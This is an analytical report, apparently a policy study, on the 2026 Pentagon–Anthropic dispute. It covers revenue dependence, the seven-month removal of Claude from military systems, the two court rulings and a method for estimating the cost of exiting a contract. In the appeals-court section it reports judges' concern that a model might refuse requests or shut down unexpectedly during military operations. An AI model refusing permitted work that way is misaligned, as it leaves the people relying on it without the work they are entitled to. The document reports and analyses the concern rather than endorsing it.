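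| Company and period | Yearly revenue | Direct share | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | Unknown, probably a few percent at most | Close to the direct share under a narrow ban; half or more under the widest |
| Palantir, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Somewhat below 41% | 41% to 54%, more if commercial customers left |
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | $71.0 billion | 65% | Up to 99% |

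Anthropic and Lockheed Martin have similar revenue, but Lockheed Martin could hardly survive without the Pentagon. It still has bargaining power because nobody else builds the F-35 fighter, so the Pentagon can't end the relationship either. The share of a firm's revenue that comes from the Pentagon therefore measures only how much the firm depends on the Pentagon, not how much the Pentagon depends on the firm.

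Palantir gets about two-fifths of its revenue from the US government, so it has a strong reason to remove Anthropic's models when the Pentagon asks, even if it disagrees with the request. The government can therefore put pressure on Anthropic through Palantir, even though Anthropic itself barely needs government revenue.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of dollars in private business was in jeopardy in the near term. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reported a much larger estimate. At Anthropic's first-quarter revenue rate, a $500 million loss would have been under 3 percent of annual revenue, and a $2 billion loss about 11 percent.

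A federal appeals court considered these claims in April, when Anthropic asked it to suspend the designation during the lawsuit, and refused the request. The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic against forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. They described that harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*.

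The ruling was less dismissive than the phrase sounds. The judges accepted that Anthropic had documented some potentially significant losses, particularly if other agencies also dropped Claude, and that the company would probably suffer some harm that winning the case could not repair.

Anthropic had partly undercut its own argument, because Amodei had publicly reassured customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. The judges quoted this as a reason to doubt the size of the losses. The two positions can be consistent, since customers may leave even if the ban doesn't legally apply to them. But a company in this situation has to reassure its customers while persuading the court that the damage is large.

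The judges also cited evidence that the refusal had helped the company. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store. An article in Digiday, a marketing publication, suggested that the lost $200 million might prove "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". This evidence is weak because neither a download ranking nor a comment about marketing shows how much money came in.

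*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue then grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending, on average, about nine times as much as they had then.

These figures rule out a collapse, but they are consistent with a loss of several hundred million dollars. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $500 million in the third quarter, revenue would otherwise have grown 51 percent instead of 47, and no outsider could tell the difference. Price cuts and contractual discounts alone took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters, three times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract.

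The figures also do not show that the refusal raised sales. Anthropic was already growing very fast, and annualized revenue from its coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion by February, before the ban.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from Trump's order and the designation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what will happen. Still, Anthropic was writing "may" seven months after the designation, which suggests that it had not yet identified a loss big enough to report as a fact.

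So far the judges' description has been more accurate than the company's highest estimate, partly because a California judge blocked much of the government's campaign in late March. The widest ban was never fully tested, and it might have hurt sales far more.

### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms. An investment is sunk if the investor can't get the money back by leaving. In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the amount at stake as the difference between what the investment earns in its present use and what it would earn in the next best one.

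Larkfield spent $2 million training its program for the military command and could reuse only $200,000 of that work elsewhere. Suppose it expected orders of $1.2 million a year for four years and running costs of $600,000 a year, which would have left a profit of $400,000 after the training cost. Suppose also that once the program was ready, the command offered only $700,000 a year.

Larkfield is better off accepting the lower price, which leaves it $400,000 above its running costs over the four years, while walking away would save only the $200,000. Even if it accepts, it loses $1.6 million on the whole venture. If the command has already bought its guaranteed minimum, it can carry out the threat by ordering nothing more, and the legal rule against terminating a contract just to get a better bargain would not help Larkfield.

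Larkfield can also press for better terms when the contract comes up for renewal, because by then the command would have to pay to switch. The side with the better alternative at that point gains. A firm that expects its customer to press for better terms will invest less in that customer or ask for the money up front, and the command may end up with a program that fits its work badly.

The demand can also concern something other than price. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to drop agreed limits on use resembled hold-up, since it came after the company had spent years building for classified work. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic was exploiting the military's investment, since analysts had built their work around Claude. The label fits the Pentagon's demand better, because the Pentagon wanted new terms. But Anthropic's investment in classified work was probably small compared with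 its commercial business, which left the Pentagon little to threaten.

### Whether cheap exit gives the government control

If the government can leave almost for free, it may gain control over how the firm behaves. The argument runs as follows:

1. The government can end the contract at little cost.
2. The firm loses something it values when the government leaves.
3. That loss is harder for the firm to bear than the government's own loss is for the government.
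4. Officials can make their continued business depend on what the firm does.
5. The firm therefore accepts terms it would refuse if the government were bound for longer.

The first premise is true of the contract but less true of the product, because moving most classified work off Claude took six months. The fourth premise is also mostly true, although officials are not allowed to punish a contractor for its opinions.

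Whether the second and third premises hold depends on the firm. They fit Larkfield well, and they would fit a start-up whose investors are counting on a Pentagon contract. But a firm with large commercial sales can refuse, as Anthropic did. The contract itself was worth at most about a day of Anthropic's revenue.

Officials then turned to threats and bans that had little to do with the contract, probably because losing the contract was not enough to change Anthropic's mind.

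As a regulator, the government can stop a company's sales even to customers who have never dealt with the Pentagon, and a low defense share of revenue offers no protection against such an order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported one observer's worry that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order.

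Revenue also doesn't explain why the developers chose differently. OpenAI had an equally small agreement and accepted "all lawful purposes", with some stated limits. It may have been satisfied with those limits, afraid of the treatment Anthropic was getting, or hoping for larger contracts later.

A company's bargaining power also depends on who controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters after the offering. An independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force the company to settle with the Pentagon, whereas a firm with ordinary governance might give in with a much smaller share of its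 revenue at risk.

### What could make developers more dependent

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, defense work would have to bring in about $6.8 billion a year to reach 10 percent of the company's revenue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found a combined $5.8 billion earmarked for the defense work of nine AI firms. A younger developer such as Reflection could become dependent on a much smaller contract, because $50 million might be most of its income.

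Fixed costs can make a small share of revenue matter more. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It owes minimum payments for computing even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers pay only for what they use. If sales fell short, a steady government contract would be worth more to the company than its size suggests. For now Anthropic has a large cushion, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

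Government-funded computing would probably make a developer dependent faster than government orders would. Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX suggests how. Payments under the deal could reach $3.1 billion a month and $120.5 billion through 2029, but Fried notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A developer could hardly replace that much capacity in three months. If the government owned the data centers, it could threaten the developer's whole business by withdrawing computing, even if it bought almost nothing from the company.

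Lobbying, by contrast, makes it harder for the government to leave. In 2012 and 2013 Congress provided nearly half a billion dollars for upgraded Abrams tanks that Army leaders had said they didn't need, partly to keep a plant in Lima, Ohio, running. An AI model has no single factory for lawmakers to defend, and a finished data center employs relatively few people. Maven is easier to lobby for because it is a program of record, which gives Palantir and its allies in Congress a budget line to protect.

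Anthropic's political activity hasn't given it that kind of protection. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, the company told investors that its public positions could bring it worse treatment than similar rivals in government contracts and enforcement. It still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy, which a company that depended on Pentagon contracts might not risk.

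## The removal of Claude from US military systems in 2026

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but the military had built part of its intelligence work around Claude. According to the Pentagon, removing the model took about seven months, roughly five weeks longer than officials had allowed. The Pentagon began the work during the war with Iran, against the wishes of many users. But rival developers were already under contract, the president had ordered the change, and Anthropic had offered to help.

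### The dispute over two restrictions

The dispute began with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday work. In fall 2025 officials told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its restrictions on use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company agreed to drop all but two, those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted both for about two years.

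Dario Amodei gave mainly practical reasons for keeping the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. He thought Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic added that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose.

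The Pentagon believed suppliers should not add their own limits to those set by law. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

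The disagreement did not require a ban. The Pentagon could have dealt with the doubts about reliability by not using Claude for such work, which required no contract term. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted a model without the restrictions.

### The orders of February 27

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses, and Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

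The paperwork came afterward. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Soon afterward, Michael announced on X that the talks were over, as Scientific American reported.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also required officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense suppliers. The California court dates the order to March 5. The AI news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later appeals court opinion, gives March 6. The deadline therefore fell on September 1 or 2.

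### Why the government did more than end a contract

A designation applies to the supplier, whichever contract its product comes through, so it also covered the copies of Claude inside Palantir's system.

| | Terminating a contract | Designating the supplier | Hegseth's February 27 order to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Work under that contract | Supply of the company's products for covered military systems | Any business between Anthropic and a military contractor |
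| Subcontracts | Ends those under the terminated contract | Bars the company as a subcontractor | Bars them even if the work has nothing to do with the military |
| Future work | The company can compete again | The company can't compete for covered work | The company can't sell to any military contractor |
| Legal test | Termination is in the government's interest | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and milder measures won't do | None, because no statute authorized it |

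Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or for commanding forces. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to MeriTalk, the designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the written determination under the 2018 act, dated March 3, until March 19. The company had already sued on March 9.

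The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The government told the California court that those channels would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That argument has some merit because an agency has no contract with a subcontractor.

But the court noted that Michael's assessment never mentioned this problem, and that the government already has a procedure for it. Officials can debar a company, which bars it from federal contracts and, in most cases, from larger subcontracts. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond. The subcontract limit exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it might have left some uses of Claude unaffected.

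A designation also put far more pressure on Anthropic than a termination would have, since the contract was worth little to the company. Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24, before anyone at the Pentagon had written a risk assessment, and Michael was still negotiating the day after Hegseth signed it. This looks more like bargaining than fear of sabotage. The California court went further and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

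The Pentagon may never have terminated its own agreement with the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the department canceled its contracts after the designation. But the government argued in the California case that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and its own statement is the better evidence. The court attributed the lack of terminations to its injunction of March 26, which had restored the position before the ban. If the prototype agreement survived, the Pentagon removed the product while the contract was still in force.

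### How the military removed Claude

Civilian agencies mostly acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on February 27, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub".

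An agency can switch off a chatbot this quickly if nobody has built much on it. Some civilian work was harder to separate from Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services asked its staff to work out which of their tasks depended on Claude.

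Early in the phase-out, Reuters reported in a March article published by Air Force Times that Palantir's Maven system used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its own software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

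Individual users also faced losing the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Many Pentagon programmers had relied on Claude Code. An official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some data searches by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

The Pentagon also told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to start phasing them out. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government and were unsure what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude's help. A company can remove a model quickly, but code the model has already written may be spread throughout a program, and nobody may have kept track of it.

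#### Slow compliance

Many users didn't want to switch from Claude. A contractor told Reuters that career IT staff at the Pentagon hated the order because they had only just got operators comfortable with AI. Some users were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the switch, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline.

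Contractors had reason to delay removing Claude in March, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had been exchanging contract drafts after the ban, and on March 26 the California court suspended the ban and the section 3252 designation. But the injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the parallel designation under the 2018 act, so the removal could continue. A contractor had to choose between rebuilding its product around another model and making a temporary change that it could reverse if Anthropic came back. A temporary change protects against wasted work, but the contractor has to maintain part of the old system.

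#### The replacements

Google, OpenAI and xAI already had prototype agreements, so the Pentagon did not have to start its search for new suppliers from scratch. By April, generals and combatant commanders were also calling small AI start-ups, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

The Pentagon had Anthropic's rivals under contract, but their models were not yet ready for classified work. On June 8, more than three months into the phase-out, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

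Accounts conflict on how well the new models work. The contractor who spoke to Reuters in March called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both, as Vincent reported. Both accounts could be accurate, because the developers released better models between March and September. But Michael was defending a decision he had helped to make, and he gave no test results.

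An official who uses GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, was less satisfied. This person pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The gap seems to be due more to the portal than to the replacement models, since the official complained that users could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to their email. It also doesn't measure what the military lost by dropping Claude, because Claude was never on that portal.

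### Forecasts and outcome

Predictions in March of how long the removal would take differed widely, partly because they covered different parts of the work. Scientific American reported that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users would take much longer. A contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

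| Forecast or target in March 2026 | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Changing the model itself | Plausible, but a small part of the work |
| Months | Recertifying systems that used Claude | Broadly right |
| Six months | Removing Claude from all military systems | About 90 percent done after six months |
| 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an old one | The Pentagon reported that Claude was gone after about seven months |

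The last forecast overestimated how long it would take to remove Claude. It may have been more accurate about how long some of the replacements would take to get full approval, because an agency can stop using one product before the next is fully approved. Where Palantir could replace only the model inside Maven, the military also avoided certifying a whole new system.

Michael gave the most detailed official account on September 10, about a week after the deadline. He said roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved, all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and the rest would move by the end of September. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If he was counting systems, the remaining tenth could have included some of the most heavily used ones.

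On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre also ran the story, as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before, which contradicts Michael's statement that Maven had moved off it months earlier.

Maven is a large system with many users, so Palantir may have switched most of its functions by the summer and left Claude in a few. Or Michael may have meant that a replacement was available, while some people went on using the old model. One of the accounts could also be wrong. Michael spoke on the record and had access to the facts, but he had a reason to make the move look easy while the department was in court. The BBC's sources were anonymous. The delay past the deadline makes it somewhat more likely that pieces of Claude were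 still in place in late September, but it doesn't show that they were in Maven.

Reports also differ on the length of the delay. Retelling the BBC's story, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) wrote in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August and was about two months late because it was in so many systems. The dates, however, support a delay of just over one month.

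The Pentagon may not have given up Anthropic's models entirely. In April the company began offering its Mythos model to selected users for cybersecurity work. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The NSA was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest of the department removed the old ones. It is unclear whether the October announcement covered the NSA's use.

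#### The cost

Neither Michael nor Saunders nor the California court said how much the removal cost. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and said the military was losing productivity as well as money. Much of the expense would be hard to find in any budget, because it consists of users' lost time and work that Palantir and other contractors did under existing contracts.

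Even a little lost time would cost more than the government had committed to Anthropic directly. If 1,000 users each lost one hour a week for 25 weeks, at an assumed $80 an hour, the cost would be $2 million, about the sum obligated on the prototype agreement. The number of people affected was probably much larger.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the 2018 act has its own route for appeals. A company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the government's other actions in federal district court in California, and filed both cases on March 9.

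#### The California judgment

On August 27, Judge Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics in their posts, and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became hostile in the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, since the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and had raised no concern about the supply chain until the dispute became public.

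The Supreme Court gives officials some extra latitude when they respond to a contractor's speech by ending or refusing a contract, as in the case of the Kansas trash hauler. Lin held that this latitude did not apply here because the government had gone far beyond a decision about its own contracts. If the Pentagon had only ended its agreement and told Palantir to use another model, its actions would have been much easier to defend.

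Lin also ruled that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk as section 3252 defines it. That law covers the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at secret attacks, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Michael had first warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and they dropped that argument. They argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

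The procedure was faulty too. The law requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done so. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. The company had no chance to respond before the ban took effect, which violated its right to due process.

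Lin left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, thought Lin had missed the real problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is a good argument for choosing another vendor, but it does less to justify barring other companies from unrelated business with the original one. The government had by then stopped defending that part of Hegseth's order.

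#### The appeals court's decision

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a risk the law covers. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models that shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

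This fear differs from the one the government had abandoned in California. A model may refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even if the developer has no access to it. Proof that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off therefore doesn't address Katsas's concern. The Pentagon's tests before installation partly address it, since they include prompts like those the military expects to use, but tests can't cover every situation in a war.

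The weak point is that other models could also refuse. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of the models that replaced Claude, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. Anthropic stood apart because it refused to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat that refusal as a security matter.

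Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic met the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary almost certainly omits a "not", because she would have had little reason to dissent on that point if she held that view.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. For contractors, the September ruling matters more because it keeps Claude out of defense work. Blank Rome's lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that did so would be doing more than the law requires, much as Hegseth's original order had demanded. The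 industry group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

#### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also objected that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

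The request was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, because no court has suggested that the Pentagon must buy it.

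### What made this removal easier than most

The military was still in the early stages of using Claude. Kahn, the Georgetown researcher, said in March that the department used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon. Reuters found that some users had built agents, but Claude mostly ran on top of other software. An agency with a tuned model or many agents would have far more to rebuild.

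Political pressure also sped up the work. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A program manager who just prefers another supplier can't order the whole department to switch within six months, and has to compete with other projects for programmers and security officials' attention.

Anthropic had also offered to help with the move and could not have shut off the installed models, so the military had a working product until the replacements were ready. A supplier that runs its own controls, as OpenAI does, could more easily make a departure difficult.

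The removal probably also took longer because users had reason to expect a settlement or a court order in Anthropic's favor, and because the military was using Claude in the conflict with Iran when the phase-out began. If the two sides had agreed in January to part, with Anthropic's help and no lawsuit, fewer people would have waited to see whether the order would last. That might have saved some weeks, but the Pentagon would still have had to test rival models for its classified networks. It had relied on one model there, which Michael called a mistake regardless of the dispute.

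Anthropic could probably return faster than a newcomer could enter. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company for its Top Secret facility clearance and left that clearance in place when the dispute began. But Palantir and the military's own developers have now rebuilt their workflows around other models and would have to be persuaded to redo that work.

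## How to judge a contract's exit and keep it open

Before signing a contract, an agency can judge how hard it will be to leave by estimating the exit time and exit cost. Exit time runs from the decision to leave until a substitute does the work equally well and the old product is gone. Exit cost is what the agency spends and loses during that time. Removing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. Replacing an office chatbot could take a few weeks, and replacing a model trained on secret files more than a year.

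### Estimating time and cost

Many steps can run side by side, so adding up their lengths overstates the exit time. What counts is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which project planners call the critical path. To find it, the assessor lists each step, how long it takes and which steps must come first. Then:

finish of a step = its own length + the latest finish among the steps it waits for

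The exit time is the finish of the last step. The exit cost has four parts:

exit cost = settlement + running two systems at once + rebuilding + lost work

Rebuilding includes testing the substitute and getting it authorized. Lost work is the number of users times the hours each loses times the cost of an hour. Switching the old product off early adds to the lost work without shortening the exit, which under this definition lasts until the substitute is ready.

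When steps run side by side, using the average length of each step underestimates the total wait. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to take 10 weeks or 20. Each takes 15 weeks on average, but both finish within 10 weeks only one time in four, so the average wait for both is 17.5 weeks. An assessor should therefore estimate a good case and a bad case as well as a central one.

| Fact to collect | What it affects |
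|---|---|
| Every contract, license and system the product runs through | Which agreements to change, and how much to rebuild |
| Notice periods, option dates, guaranteed minimums and fees owed after leaving | The settlement, and how long the supplier must stay |
| Substitutes already authorized on the same network | Authorization time |
| Who holds the data, prompts, test cases and tuned weights, and in what format | Rebuilding |
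| Numbers of users, workflows and agents | Rebuilding, retraining and lost work |
| Who can switch the product off | How suddenly the supplier could leave |
| Clearances of the substitute's staff | When classified work can start |
| The firm's other customers, and the staff it could reassign | The firm's exit cost |

The firm needs its own estimate of exit time and cost. Its exit time runs until its last duty to the government ends and it has closed or moved any classified work. Its exit cost, excluding sunk investments, is the profit it gives up, the pay of staff it can't reassign, closing costs the government doesn't cover, and any business it loses elsewhere.

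### Three invented contracts

These examples value an hour of a user's time at $80.

#### An office assistant offered beside rivals

A military headquarters pays $25,000 a week for an assistant that 5,000 people use to draft and summarize documents. The portal that hosts it already offers two rivals. The headquarters needs two weeks to collect shared prompts and typical tasks, and two more to test a rival on them. It can then spend three weeks revising the prompts while it retrains users, which takes four weeks. Because those last two steps overlap, the exit takes eight weeks rather than 11, and retraining takes up half of that time.

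The headquarters pays no settlement because it can stop ordering. Running both assistants during the retraining costs $100,000, and revising prompts and testing cost another $100,000. If each user loses three hours, the lost work comes to $1.2 million, far more than all the other costs combined.

#### A model inside a targeting platform

A prime contractor's platform uses a licensed model to pick out vehicles in surveillance images for 2,000 analysts. The license costs $125,000 a week. A rival developer is under contract with the government, but nobody has authorized its model for this network.

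| Step | Weeks | Can start | Finishes in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the model | 4 | At once | 4 |
| Agree on the change with the prime contractor | 6 | At once | 6 |
| Authorize the rival model | 16 | At once | 16 |
| Rebuild 40 workflows | 14 | Once the uses are known and the prime has agreed | 20 |
| Test the new model | 8 | After rebuilding and authorization | 28 |
| Run both models while analysts retrain | 8 | After testing | 36 |

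The steps add up to 56 weeks, but some overlap, so the exit takes 36. Rebuilding the workflows is the longest step in the sequence that determines the exit time. Authorization takes two weeks longer than rebuilding but finishes four weeks before anyone needs it, so halving it would save no time. If authorization took 40 weeks, the whole exit would take 56.

The prime still owes the old developer $1.5 million in fees for the 12 weeks after the removal, which it passes on to the government. Running both models costs $1 million, and rebuilding and testing cost $7 million. If each analyst loses two hours a week for ten weeks, that adds $3.2 million. No dollar figure covers the risk that a new model's mistakes lead to a strike on the wrong target, so the assessor should report it separately.

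#### A model trained on classified data

A defense agency pays a developer $250,000 a week to train and run a model on classified reports in a government data center. The developer prepared the training examples, and the contract doesn't specify who owns them. After eight weeks of argument, the agency learns it can't reuse them, and its analysts take 30 weeks to write new ones.

Meanwhile, the new developer's engineers wait about 35 weeks for Top Secret clearances, the current average. Once the examples and engineers are ready, training takes six weeks, testing ten, authorization 12, and running both models eight. The whole exit takes 74 weeks, or about 17 months.

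Writing new examples is the longest step, but getting clearances takes only three weeks less. Owning the examples from the start would therefore have saved the agency three weeks, and finding cleared engineers without securing the examples would have saved nothing. With both, the exit would take 36 weeks.

The analysts' 50,000 hours on the new examples cost $4 million, and engineers, computing and testing cost another $12 million. The agency also pays a $4 million settlement and $2 million for the overlap. The model's 300 users lose work worth about $0.9 million.

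| | Office assistant | Targeting platform | Classified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit time | 8 weeks | 36 weeks | 74 weeks |
| Step that matters most to the time | Retraining users | Rebuilding workflows | Writing training examples |
| Settlement | $0 | $1.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Running two systems | $0.1 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Rebuilding | $0.1 million | $7.0 million | $16.0 million |
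| Lost work | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | $0.9 million |
| **Exit cost** | **$1.4 million** | **$12.7 million** | **$22.9 million** |
| Wait for a full replacement if the supplier leaves on 90 days' notice | None | 23 weeks | 61 weeks |

The last row may matter most to a commander. It is the exit time minus the supplier's 13 weeks of notice, which is how long the work would suffer if the firm chose to leave.

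#### The same contracts from the firm's side

The office assistant's developer can leave when the current order runs out, and might give up $0.5 million of profit a year. The targeting model's developer might give up $4 million a year, and could lose more if the prime contractor, annoyed at having to rebuild, also dropped its model from other products.

The developer of the classified model could be held to its contract the longest. Suppose it has an ordinary procurement contract with one option year left, plus clauses for a six-month extension and a 90-day handover. The government could then keep it for 21 months after the current period ends, longer than the agency needs to replace it. Under a negotiated agreement with 90 days' notice, the developer could leave in three months, and the agency would face the 61-week wait for a replacement. In either case, the developer might lose $4 million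 of profit in the first year. It would lose another $1.5 million if its 30 cleared engineers, who cost $200,000 a year each, had no other work for three months.

### Which rules apply to which contract

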